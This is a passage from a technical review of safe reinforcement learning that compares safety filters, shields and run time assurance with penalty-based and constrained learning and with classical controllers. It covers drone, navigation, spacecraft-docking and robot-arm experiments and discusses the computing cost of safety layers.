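Adding the filter to the plain agent after training lowered its reward by 21.9 points. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the figure of eight extends about 5% beyond the permitted positions, so perfect tracking would break the limit. Training behind the filter recovered up to 13.9 points. The remaining 8 points could come from the limits, a cautious filter or imperfect learning, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

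Training with a well-chosen violation penalty and no filter gave most of the same improvement in return. The best filtered agent scored only 3.8 points higher, with standard deviations of about 14. The stronger argument for filtering during training is that it cut violations from 67% of steps to 0.22% and sped up learning. Agents with all three changes passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than the plain agent. Some violations remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed its limits, with a penalty for doing so, to ensure that its optimisation problem always had a solution.

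The third column shows how much the agent relies on the filter. With a correction penalty of 1, the agent scored 214.1 with the filter and 31.2 without it. With a penalty of 10, it scored 210.7 in both cases, so ending its reliance on the filter lowered its filtered score by about 3 points. But every agent still broke limits when flying without the filter, so equal scores do not mean the filter can be safely removed.

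In theory, a correction penalty should not lower the best return, because the best policy behind the filter can propose its executed actions directly and avoid incurring the penalty. The drop to 202.4 at a weight of 100 therefore comes from imperfect learning. One likely cause is that PPO samples its actions at random during training, so an agent near a limit is penalized for some of its samples even if its average action is safe. With a heavy penalty, it then learns to stay further from the limit than it needs to.

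The researchers also flew each agent five times on a real drone, where the maximum return was 375. The plain agent scored 263.5, an agent trained with a violation penalty scored 311.7, and the best filtered agent scored 316.1. The best filtered agent's return was 20% higher than the plain agent's, but as in simulation, training with the penalty gave nearly all of that gain.

### Filter, reward term, both or neither

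The drone study always combined the filter with a correction penalty in its main comparison. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) separated the two on a navigation task where an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The agent controls its own velocity, and the filter's control barrier function is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. Because there is only one constraint, the projection has the closed formula from the section on projection.

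Their reward term has two parts. One is the amount by which the proposal misses the barrier condition. The other grows with the size of the correction but never exceeds 1. Suppose an agent one metre from an obstacle may approach at up to 1 m/s but proposes 2 m/s. The first part is -1. The second is exp(-(2 - 1)² / 0.5²) - 1, or about -0.98. With the published weight of 100, the agent loses 198 points in that step, while moving towards the goal at full speed earns 20. The agent therefore has a very strong incentive to avoid actions that the filter would correct.

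Yang and colleagues trained four versions and measured how often each reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent trained without any protection. The filter had removed the consequences of bad actions during training, so the agent had little incentive to stop proposing them. Adding the reward term raised the success rate without the filter from 38.7% to 92.7%, but training with the reward term alone gave 91.9%. On this task, nearly all of what the agent learned about safety came from the reward term. The filter sped up learning and prevented collisions during training.

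If the agent trained on the reward term had been tested with the filter on, the results would have shown whether filtering during training has any lasting benefit for an agent that keeps its filter. The drone study made that comparison and found that the benefit was small.

A second test disturbed the dynamics by adding random noise to the velocity, with a standard deviation of 20% of the top speed. The agent trained with both components still succeeded in 99.0% of cases with its filter. Without the filter, its success rate fell by one point to 91.7%, while that of the agent trained on the reward term alone fell from 91.9% to 87.6%. With 1,000 tests, only the second drop is larger than sampling error. This suggests that training behind the filter made the policy somewhat more robust, although the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

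The researchers then ran a humanoid robot without a filter, partly because noisy sensor estimates make one hard to run on hardware. Agents trained with both components climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where an agent trained with neither stumbled. This is good evidence that the policy is useful, but a policy that fails in about 7% of simulated tests without its filter has no hard guarantee.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) also reports a gain from training with a shield. Its agent chooses both an action and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits are better. Removing the shield and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor. However, the experiment removed both together, and the navigation results show how much of such a gain can come from the penalty.

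### Reliance with four types of filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest study of agents' reliance on the filter, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method, and tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

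Their simplex filters switch to a backup controller, a form of failsafe replacement, while their active set invariance filters (ASIFs) are projections with barrier constraints. Either type can be explicit, with a safe set defined in advance, or implicit, simulating the backup controller to check whether a state is safe.

The tasks were keeping a pendulum within 1 radian of upright and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. The pendulum task ran only with the implicit simplex filter. In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter is supposed to enforce a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer.

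The table shows how often PPO agents docked in two dimensions. The penalty is a small fixed deduction whenever the filter intervenes.

| Filter | No penalty, filter on | No penalty, filter off | Penalty, filter on | Penalty, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Implicit simplex | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Explicit ASIF | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% |
| Implicit ASIF | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% |

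Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes learn to depend on the filter. The result varied with the random seed, and a penalty made dependence less likely. On the pendulum, PPO agents that trained with the filter and learned from their own proposed actions scored about 988 out of 1,000 whether the filter was on or off, because by the end of training they never triggered it.

Docking rates don't show the whole problem with the explicit simplex filter, which looks like the exception in the table. Without a penalty, its agents broke a safety limit on about 155 of 230 steps when the filter was off. Even with the filter on, their average return was -22.5. Only the deduction for exceeding the speed limit is large enough to produce that return, so the filter apparently did not enforce the limit. The two ASIF filters show the same pattern, with returns of -18.8 and -17.5, while agents behind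 the implicit simplex filter scored 2.0. Three of the four filters may therefore have protected their agents less than intended.

A bad filter can stop an agent from doing a task it has already learned. In three dimensions, agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations docked in 80% of tests. When the researchers switched on the implicit ASIF filter, it intervened at every step and the same agents docked in 3%. More training would not have made the filter usable, whether it was extremely conservative or faulty.

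The study also measured the reward lost by learning from corrected actions. On the pendulum, with the same filter on, PPO scored 987.8 when it learned from its own proposed actions and 850.7 when it learned from the corrected ones. In two-dimensional docking, agents that learned from corrected actions hardly ever docked. This is the on-policy problem with the safe action tuple. Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the filter was less common with the off-policy algorithm SAC, but SAC agents docked in no more than 6% of two-dimensional tests, so they had little performance to lose.

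The authors also warn that papers often give only the protected agents easier starting states. In the drone study, only the filtered agents trained exclusively from states with a safe plan, although all agents were tested from the same 100 starting states. This change improved learning by itself, so the faster training was not due to the filter alone.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training is most effective with a violation penalty and no filter, and that explicit simplex is the best of the four filters. They rank agents by their performance with the filter off, which suits a designer who plans to remove it after training. If the filter stays on, the results with it on matter more. The ASIF filters did best in those results, with agents docking in 93% to 96% of tests.

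## Safety layers against constrained learning and classical control

A verified layer requires a model, a verifier and often an invariant set. An engineer could instead use constrained reinforcement learning, which needs only a cost signal, or a classical controller designed from a model. The three-way benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues has no constrained-learning baseline, so the evidence on these alternatives comes from a few smaller studies.

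When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published work on safe learning from the original code, they found differences in set-up that favoured the safe method. Correcting for these differences removed almost all of the claimed improvement. Some studies made the unprotected agents learn to recover from crashes that no real machine would survive. Others tuned the safe method but left the ordinary algorithm at its default settings. Comparisons with a verified layer are also unequal because the layer has a model of the system and the learner usually has none.

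### How constrained learners limit cost

A Lagrangian method turns the limit on cost into a price. The learner maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the program adjusts the multiplier λ after each batch of episodes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost - d))

Here d is the limit and η is a step size. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1, d = 25 and η = 0.01. If episodes contain 60 unsafe steps on average, λ rises by 0.35 per update. A shortcut that gains 3 points of reward through 4 unsafe steps still increases the penalized return until λ reaches 0.75. Because λ keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit, it tends to overshoot. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the cost climbs again. PID-Lagrangian methods reduce this oscillation by also reacting to the size of the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising.

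Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits each policy update instead. Among policies close to the current one, it looks for the one that improves reward most while keeping predicted cost within the limit. The prediction uses the current policy's data and is reliable only near that policy, in a neighborhood called the trust region. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), an update can overshoot the limit only by a small second-order term, but solving a constrained problem at every update makes CPO slower than ordinary methods.

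Constrained learners are far from reliable on current benchmarks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares a new constrained learner with established ones on Safety Gymnasium. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier often collapsed to poor reward, poor safety or both. CPO and two related methods were safer on some of the harder tasks, but their reward was often negative. No method, including the new one, came close to perfect safety on those tasks.

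The standard for calling a policy safe is also loose. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of constrained learners, counts a policy as safe if its cost is below 25. Plain PPO, which ignores safety, met this standard in 25% of the environments at the first of three levels, 12% at the second and none at the third.

### Reducing emergency stops

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined constrained learning with a verified safety layer. Their shield is a form of failsafe replacement that prevents collisions by stopping the robot. These stops involve abrupt braking or high torques, and the robot needs time to recover from them, so the researchers studied how to make them rarer.

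Each of the agent's actions lasts several short time steps, and the shield runs at every step. It adds a complete stop to the next step of the planned motion and computes every place that the robot and the obstacles could reach during that time. If the robot's region does not overlap with any obstacle's, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

For example, a robot drives at 1 m/s towards a box one metre away and needs half a metre to stop. Its action lasts one second, divided into ten steps. The first five steps pass the safety check because the robot can still stop in time after each one. The sixth fails, so the robot brakes hard halfway through the action.

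Thumm and colleagues tried four ways to avoid this. The simplest is an intervention penalty, a fixed deduction from the reward each time the shield intervenes. In one navigation task, a deduction of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a deduction of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid the shield above all else, and its performance dropped sharply.

Proactive replacement checks whether the robot can safely complete the whole action and then stop, before the robot starts to move. If the check fails, it draws up to a fixed number of random actions and executes the first one that passes. If none passes, the robot executes a neutral action, such as zero.

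Proactive projection draws a line in space from the robot to where it would end up after taking the action and then stopping. It then finds the farthest point the robot can reach along this line without touching an obstacle's region, and plans a motion that stops there. In the example, the robot would stop just short of the box. The projection in a control barrier function's quadratic program instead minimises the distance between actions, so the results provide little evidence about that kind of layer.

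The fourth method is a PID-Lagrangian agent that incurs a cost of 1 for each emergency stop and has to keep the total below a threshold. It trains behind the same shield, so the shield still prevents the collisions and constrained learning is meant to reduce interventions.

The first experiments used Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated robot tasks and the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. In Point-Goal, a small robot has to reach a target while avoiding hazards. In Point-Button, it has to press the correct button among several while avoiding moving obstacles. Each task had two levels of difficulty. Agents trained for 2 million steps in 1,000-step episodes, with ten random seeds.

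The shielded agents had no violations in Point-Goal. In Point-Button they had no collisions but sometimes pressed the wrong button. Thumm and colleagues left the buttons out of the shield because a correct button becomes a wrong one at the moment of contact. A robot that has stopped on the button is then in violation, which breaks the assumption that stopping is always safe.

Proactive projection greatly reduced the number of emergency stops on all four tasks. Its return was slightly lower than plain shielded PPO's but higher than the shielded PID-Lagrangian agent's. Proactive replacement reduced emergency stops less, because its random draws often found no action that passed the safety check. The PID-Lagrangian agent did best on the buttons, where it significantly reduced wrong presses. Constrained learning is therefore useful for rules that are hard to verify and not critical to safety.

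In the second experiment, a robot arm with six joints had to reach a target near a moving person. Agents trained for 1 million steps with five seeds. Plain shielded PPO triggered an emergency stop in up to 7.5% of steps at the start of training and in 2.5% after training. The two proactive methods, replacement and projection, cut the rate after training to about 0.25%, or one stop instead of ten in a full 400-step episode. Replacement did not lower performance, and projection lowered it slightly. The PID-Lagrangian agent never learned a policy that both reached the target well and reduced the stops, even after tuning that the paper describes as exhaustive.

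The tuning in these comparisons does not favour the proactive methods. On Safety Gym, every agent used the settings published with the PID-Lagrangian algorithm, and on the arm, the constrained learner was the one tuned by extensive search.

The two sides had different information, however. On Safety Gym, the shield received the exact position of every obstacle, while the agents had distance sensors, so one obstacle could hide another. Thumm and colleagues consider this fair because the agent never receives the positions. But the proactive methods use the same reachability model to choose better actions, while the constrained learner has to infer what it should have avoided from a count of stops.

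The gap was wider on the robot arm. Thumm and colleagues attribute the constrained learner's failure there to the greater complexity of the task, but missing information is at least as plausible a cause. The agent observed only the offset to its target and the distance from the gripper to the person's head, so it could not reliably avoid the person's hands.

### Shields that bound the probability of failure

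*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) compares a shield directly with two constrained learners. The shield bounds the probability that an episode ever reaches an unsafe state. This is a joint chance constraint, which is weaker than a hard guarantee. The system must have finitely many states, and the designer must know the probabilities of all transitions that matter for safety.

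Before training, the method computes for each state a tight upper bound on the smallest achievable probability of failure. The agent then carries a risk budget q, the probability of failure it is still allowed. When it chooses an action, it also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets may not exceed q, and no budget may be smaller than the bound for its state.

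Suppose the failure budget is q = 0.05, and the action "forward" leads with probability 0.9 to a safe corridor and with probability 0.1 to a ledge where the probability of failure is at least 0.3. The action uses at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of the budget, so the shield allows it. The agent can assign the remaining 0.02 to the corridor or to the ledge, where it would raise the ledge's budget from 0.3 to 0.5. If the probability of failure on the ledge were at least 0.6, "forward" would need 0.06, which exceeds the budget. The agent could then choose it with probability at most 5/6 and would have to take a riskless action otherwise.

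This amounts to masking on an enlarged state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on that state keeps the probability of failure within the limit. They also prove that, if some policy stays strictly below the limit, the best return with the shield approaches the best return of any policy within the limit as the computed bounds become exact.

The experiments trained PPO behind the shield and compared it with plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

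| Task | States relevant to safety | Allowed probability of failure | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a media buffer | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, small | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, large | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Crossing a bridge over lava, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pacman with one ghost | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training on every task. On the grids and the bridges, it reached or came close to the maximum reward of 1. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint but earned far less reward. Plain PPO went straight across the lava, while the shielded agent took longer to find the safe detour.

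The shield's guarantee still allows some failures. On the small bomb grid, 25,000 steps make at least 250 episodes, so an agent that failed in the full 5% of episodes allowed would step on a bomb at least a dozen times during training.

This comparison favours the shield, which had exact transition probabilities, while the constrained learners started with no information about the danger. Training was also short, at 25,000 to 500,000 steps. That was enough for PPO behind a shield, but Thumm and colleagues trained their agents for 2 million steps on Safety Gym. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspect that the constrained learners converge slowly when the safety requirement is strict, and longer runs would have tested that. The baselines came from OmniSafe, a public software library, and the main text describes no search for better settings. The experiments show that known transition probabilities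 are valuable, but they don't show what CPO could achieve with more data.

The same imbalance exists in the Safety Gymnasium experiments of Oh and colleagues, where CPO learned from a cost signal alone. Their simulation-based filter is provably valid in these tasks because a stopped car is always safe. But the proof holds only if the simulation predicts the car's motion exactly, which is easy to achieve when the car itself is simulated.

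### Classical controllers and learners in safe-control-gym

Safety Gym gives a learner observations, rewards and costs, but no equations, so a control engineer who wants to test a controller there has to derive a model first, as Thumm and colleagues did for their shield. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides simulated tasks that a learner can use like any other environment. A controller can also request the equations of motion, the cost function and the constraints in symbolic form, from which software can compute derivatives.

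The systems are a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that flies in a vertical plane. Each has to hold a position or follow a path. The objective is to minimize the weighted squared distance from the target plus the weighted squared control effort. The learner's reward can be the negative of that sum, which gives it the same goal as the classical controllers. Users can limit states and inputs, vary the starting state and the machine's mass or length, add noise to commands and measurements, and apply outside forces.

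The classical controllers include the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a feedback rule that is optimal for a linear model, and model predictive control (MPC), which replans several steps ahead at every time step. GP-MPC adds a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns the prediction errors from data, and tightens the constraints where that model is uncertain. The reinforcement learning algorithms are PPO and SAC.

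Three further methods aim at safer or more robust learning. SafeLayer projects actions using learned constraints and has no proof of safety. RARL and RAP train against an adversary that disturbs the machine. The software also includes a predictive safety filter and a control barrier function filter. It compares classical control with reinforcement learning, but it omits Lagrangian methods and CPO, the constrained learners that the machine learning community uses most.

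| Measure | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | LQR, GP-MPC, PPO, SAC | All completed both tasks; LQR tracked the drone's path poorly |
| Training data | GP-MPC, PPO, SAC | GP-MPC needed a tenth of the data or less |
| Share of time in violation | GP-MPC, barrier filter, PPO with SafeLayer, plain PPO | The first three were similar after training; plain PPO was worse |
| Changed pole length | LQR, GP-MPC, PPO variants, RAP | LQR and GP-MPC seemed less affected |
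| Noise on the command | LQR, GP-MPC, PPO variants, RAP | No clear advantage for LQR and GP-MPC |

Most of the results are shown as plots, and the few numbers in the text are about how much data each method needs. PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to reach the performance GP-MPC had before any training. GP-MPC started from a model whose parameters were deliberately overestimated by 150%, yet on the cart it closely matched an LQR that had the true parameters. GP-MPC and the barrier filter also needed much less data than PPO with SafeLayer to reduce violations.

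Yuan and colleagues attribute most of GP-MPC's advantage in data efficiency to its prior model. The reinforcement learning agents had no equations, so the experiment measures how much even a poor model helps and is weak evidence about which algorithm learns better. They state that optimal tuning was beyond the scope of the work and that PPO learned more stably with larger batches. After enough data, PPO and SAC performed about as well as GP-MPC on the cart, and PPO matched it on the drone.

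One test used a path that was wider than the permitted region, so the drone could not track it perfectly and stay safe. Linear MPC with the wrong parameters broke the limits more than GP-MPC or PPO with SafeLayer. GP-MPC balanced tracking and safety, while PPO with SafeLayer had difficulty doing so. SafeLayer accounts for only the next step, so it can act too late when the drone approaches a limit at speed.

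In the robustness tests, PPO performed better with a changed pole length when trained on poles of many lengths. RAP performed well with noise on the command, which resembles the disturbances in its training, but less well with a different pole length. GP-MPC ran at a lower control frequency to reduce computing time, which may have let noise build up between corrections.

Later studies with the software have mostly tested filters. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used it for their drone experiments. They argue that constrained learners are a poor choice for training on a physical machine because such learners may have to break the limits to learn them.

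*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a barrier filter on the cart-pole. The filter uses a Koopman model, which approximates nonlinear motion with a linear model that has more variables. The learners' results are averages over three seeds.

| Method | Return | Share of steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with the Koopman filter | 88.6 | 0% |
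| SAC | 88.5 | 23.0% |
| SAC with a penalty | 54.4 | 21.8% |
| LQR | 5.5 | 16.4% |

The filter removed the violations without lowering the return. The penalty hardly reduced violations, and its return varied widely between seeds (standard deviation 38). The filter's optimisation has a slack variable that lets it exceed the constraint if necessary, so the absence of violations was measured but is not guaranteed.

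The LQR row is weak evidence against classical control because it comes from a single run and the table gives the same value, 5.5, for its return and its cost. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, LQR stabilised the same kind of system without difficulty.

### Switching to a backup or changing the action least

Aerospace engineers call a safety layer run time assurance. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) compared the types of filter that Hamilton and colleagues later used in training. Its switching filters are a form of failsafe replacement, and its optimisation filters are projections. Instead of a learning agent, it used an aggressive LQR controller that ignores the safety limits.

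A 12-kilogram spacecraft, with thrusters that produce up to 1 newton along each axis, approaches another spacecraft in orbit. Its speed may not exceed 10 m/s along any axis. Its speed also may not exceed 0.2 m/s plus 0.0041 m/s for each metre of distance, which is about 4.3 m/s at 1 kilometre and 0.6 m/s at 100 metres.

Each type came in an explicit and an implicit version. The explicit filters check the speed limits directly, while the implicit ones simulate the backup controller, which steers the spacecraft into an elliptical orbit around its target where it can stay without using fuel. All four filters used the same exact model and protected the same controller from the same starting point, 9.85 kilometres from the target.

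All four safety filters kept the spacecraft within its limits. The explicit switching filter let it move along the edge of the safe set, while the explicit optimisation filter intervened earlier and kept it from touching the edge. The implicit switching filter alternated rapidly between the LQR and the backup controller. The implicit optimisation filter behaved almost exactly like the explicit optimisation filter. Explicit optimisation took 3.25 times as long to compute as explicit switching, implicit switching took 11.31 times as long, and implicit optimisation took 13.33 times as long.

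Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit filters whenever an engineer can define the invariant set. They recommend switching filters for simulations that run faster than real time, and optimisation-based filters for physical tests and operation because these interfere least and handle several constraints better. They describe one simulated approach per filter, which illustrates the differences but does not show how often they occur.

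The safety proof also has a gap. One lemma gives the thrust needed to obey the distance-dependent speed limit, and with the published values it requires an acceleration of about 0.29 m/s². The lemma leaves out the mass, and a force of 1 newton accelerates 12 kilograms at only 0.083 m/s². The limits may well be enforceable anyway, since the lemma assumes a closing speed of 41 m/s, far above the permitted 10 m/s per axis, but the published argument does not establish this. The implicit filters looked only 5 seconds ahead, while braking from 10 m/s at 0.083 m/s² takes about two minutes.

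Hamilton and colleagues trained agents with and without these filters, using the same algorithm settings and starting states throughout. Their docking experiments are therefore among the fairest comparisons of a safety layer with a soft constraint, in this case a simple violation penalty. The table shows PPO agents in two-dimensional docking, trained with or without the explicit switching filter and tested without it. Agents trained with the filter were penalized when it intervened or when they exceeded the speed limit.

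| Training | Docked | Steps in violation per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 83% | 155 |
| Filter and penalty | 89% | 1.2 |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the reduction in violations, and the filter for most of the gain in docking. Agents trained with both the penalty and the filter docked more often than agents trained with the penalty alone, and broke the limits about equally often. These tests ran without the filter, so the 155 steps in violation show only that agents trained behind it without a penalty did not learn to respect the limits themselves. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that a switching filter helps learning because it lets the agent explore freely until the last moment, whereas an optimisation filter restricts exploration near the limits and produces more repetitive data.

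## Computing time

Dunlap and colleagues compared four spacecraft filters that enforced the same limits, and the slowest took more than 13 times as long per decision as the fastest. A safety layer can add computing time in four ways. Before training, an engineer computes the safe set and perhaps a backup controller. At every step, the layer checks an action and may then have to find another one to execute. Some learning algorithms also need the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed one.

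| Layer | Before training | Checks per step | Finding the executed action | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failsafe replacement | Safe set, backup controller | One | Run the backup controller | None |
| Sampling replacement | Safe set | One, plus one per draw | Draw until an action passes | None |
| Mask over a list | Safe set | One per listed action | Rescale the probabilities | Ordinary softmax |
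| Projection in the environment | Safe set or barrier function | One | Solve an optimisation problem | None |
| Projection in the policy | Safe set or barrier function | One | Solve an optimisation problem | Through the solution |
| Ray mask | Safe set | None | Find the centre and the distance to the edge | Only for some algorithms |

Replacement and projection need to search for a substitute only when the proposed action fails the safety check. A ray mask moves almost every action towards the centre of the safe set, so it must run its full computation at every step.

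### Work before training

The engineer computes the safe set only once, but the computation grows steeply with the number of state variables. Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis covers the state space with a grid. At 100 grid points per variable, four variables need 100 million points and six need a trillion. Shields like the one for the water tank are built from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, while that needed to use it grows only linearly.

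In Pranger and Könighofer's software library, the user sets the risk threshold after the offline computation, so changing it from 1% to 0.1% doesn't require repeating the computation. During training, the layer only has to translate the agent's observation into a state of the model and look up the risks for that state. Pranger and Könighofer call the offline computation potentially intensive but give no running times. They advise leaving out any state variable that doesn't matter for safety, because their algorithms list every state explicitly and are therefore restricted to small models.

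How the engineer stores the safe set affects the later cost too. Krasowski and colleagues computed their invariant set as a zonotope and then converted it into flat walls. The conversion becomes too expensive in higher dimensions because the number of walls explodes. A zonotope with p generators in n dimensions can have as many as

2 × (number of ways to choose n - 1 generators out of p)

walls. That is up to 31,008 for 20 generators in six dimensions, and about 4.6 billion for 40 generators in twelve.

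*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the conversion by using a linear program to test whether the zonotope of possible next states fits inside the safe one. If the safe zonotope has 40 generators and the disturbance adds two, this program has 120 unknowns. An exact test is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The linear program instead checks a stricter condition and can reject a set that does fit. Keeping the generators therefore saves work beforehand but makes each check slower and a little more conservative.

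*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer that predicts all the states a machine can reach over the next moments, for every possible action at once. The computation grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables, so doubling them multiplies it by 32. This layer can also do part of its work offline. It computes the predictions for whole regions of the state space in advance, then extracts the part for the current state during use.

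The number of regions again grows exponentially with the number of variables. A car's equations of motion don't depend on its position or heading, though, so the engineer doesn't have to divide up those variables. Kochdumper and colleagues stored 5 predictions for a model racing car, 60 for a simulated road car and 256 for a two-rotor drone.

### The work in each step

A check against 31,008 walls with six state variables takes about 186,000 multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a millisecond. This estimate assumes a linear model, for which the program can compute the disturbance term once and reuse it.

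Failsafe replacement needs one such check and one run of the backup controller, however many actions exist. A mask over a list checks every action, so its computing time grows linearly with the length of the list. If a check takes 10 microseconds, a list of 1,000 actions takes 10 milliseconds. But the list grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A robot with six joints and ten settings per joint has a million actions, which would take 10 seconds to check. Replacement by a uniform draw takes as long as masking if the program first works out the whole safe set.

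Projection with a quadratic objective and linear constraints takes polynomial time. If there is only one barrier constraint, a closed-form solution replaces the solver.

The projection of Kochdumper and colleagues is harder to compute because its safe set may not be convex. To guarantee that the car misses an obstacle, the layer requires every position the car could reach to lie beyond at least one of the obstacle's sides, and the solver has to choose which one. A 0-or-1 variable for each side represents this choice, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. The layer divides the future into short time intervals, and the choice must be made for each interval in which the car might hit the obstacle. With ten such intervals and a four-sided obstacle, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Solvers can rule out most of them without trying them, but the general problem is NP-hard,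 so in the worst case the time can grow exponentially.

Kochdumper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce computing time. One is to merge nearly identical constraints from neighbouring intervals, which also removes integer variables. Others are to replace curved constraints with slightly stricter straight ones, or to search only the largest convex part of the safe set, as most projection layers do. These three methods reject some safe actions. The solver can also split the search among more processor cores, which requires more hardware but doesn't reject any safe actions.

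### Response time in use

In use, the layer has to finish before the machine needs its next command. Kochdumper and colleagues give the average time their solver took.

| System | Average solver time | Time until the next plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two-rotor drone, simulated | 4 ms | 20 ms |
| Road car, simulated | 43 ms | 400 ms |
| Road car, constraints merged | 35 ms | 400 ms |
| Model racing car, real | 140 ms | As soon as the solver finishes |

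The drone takes the least computing time because its safe set is convex and the problem has no integer variables. Merging constraints cut the road car's solver time by 19%. The car reached its goal in 1,924 of 2,000 traffic scenarios, compared with 1,925 without merging, and had no collisions in either case. The racing car used its on-board processor, which is slower than the one in the simulations.

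The drone's solver takes an average of 4 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond control period. That leaves 16 milliseconds for reading the sensors, running the agent's network, looking up the predicted states and building the constraints. If the solver needs 25 milliseconds at one step, however, the drone has no new command when the period ends. A control engineer would therefore also want the longest solver time, which the published figures don't include.

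The machine also keeps moving while the solver works. The racing car's top speed is 0.5 m/s, so it covers up to 7 centimetres in 140 milliseconds. A road car at 30 m/s covers 1.3 metres in 43 milliseconds. A proof that assumes the car hasn't moved since the computation started uses a position that is wrong by that distance.

Kochdumper and colleagues describe a standard way to account for computing time. The designer allots a fixed time to the computation, and the layer predicts every state the machine could reach by the end of that time, then verifies the new action from all of these states. If the solver exceeds its allotted time, the machine follows the last verified plan or performs a failsafe manoeuvre. The road car plans 0.8 seconds ahead but normally executes only the first 0.4, which leaves 0.4 seconds of verified plan in reserve, about nine times the average solver time.

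With this remedy, a slower layer has to be more conservative. Suppose the layer on the rail takes a whole step to compute an action. It has to choose the next action, b, before it knows how the wind will affect the current one. If the current action should bring the cart to position p, the cart will be somewhere between p - 0.1 and p + 0.1, and the wind in the next step can add another 0.1. The action b is therefore safe only if p + b lies between -0.3 and 0.3. A layer that computes instantly allows -0.4 to 0.4, so the slow layer's verified range is a quarter smaller, even though its model of the wind is just as good.

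### Overhead in training

A simulator can be paused while the safety layer computes, so a slow layer lengthens training without endangering anything. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients* measured the slowdown on a pendulum over 10,000 steps with three learning algorithms. Short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC) differentiates the reward through the simulator and the layer. PPO and SAC don't, and the layer only changed the actions they had chosen. The table gives training time as a multiple of the same algorithm's time without a layer.

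| Layer | SHAC | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Ray mask | 9.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |

Projection made training take at least four times as long, and the ray mask took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as projection. Training took longer because the pendulum task specifies safe states, so the layer has to compute the safe actions. Projection does this by solving one quadratic program, constrained to keep every possible next state in the safe set.

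The ray mask needs the centre of the safe action set, which the task doesn't supply. It solves a conic program to fit a large zonotope inside the set and uses the zonotope's centre instead. It then solves a linear program, which is usually faster than a conic program, to find the distance from that centre to the edge of the set. The formula that moves the action takes almost no time.

If the designer supplies the safe actions as a zonotope, its description includes the centre, so the conic program is unnecessary. The ray mask then solves one linear program per step, while projection still solves one quadratic program. The order in the table might well reverse in that case, but the paper has no timings for it.

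Estimating the centre by projecting the proposed action and then taking a midpoint needs less computation, because it requires solving a quadratic program instead of a conic one. With this estimate, the layer also leaves safe actions unchanged. But the trained agents performed worse, with the return falling from -251 to -432 on a quadrotor and from about -8,800 to about -79,600 on an energy task. The paper suggests that learning depends more on the layer being smooth than on it intervening rarely.

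The derivative seems to account for a smaller part of the overhead. The software differentiates the conditions that the solution satisfies instead of tracing back through every step of the solver, which keeps memory use constant. The layer added between 8% and 36% more time to SHAC than to the other two algorithms, relative to each algorithm's baseline. Since the baselines differ, this is only a rough guide to how much time the derivative takes.

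Passing the gradient through the ray mask unchanged avoids computing the mask's derivative. With that shortcut, 5 of 30 SHAC runs failed to converge, whereas all 30 converged with the true derivative.

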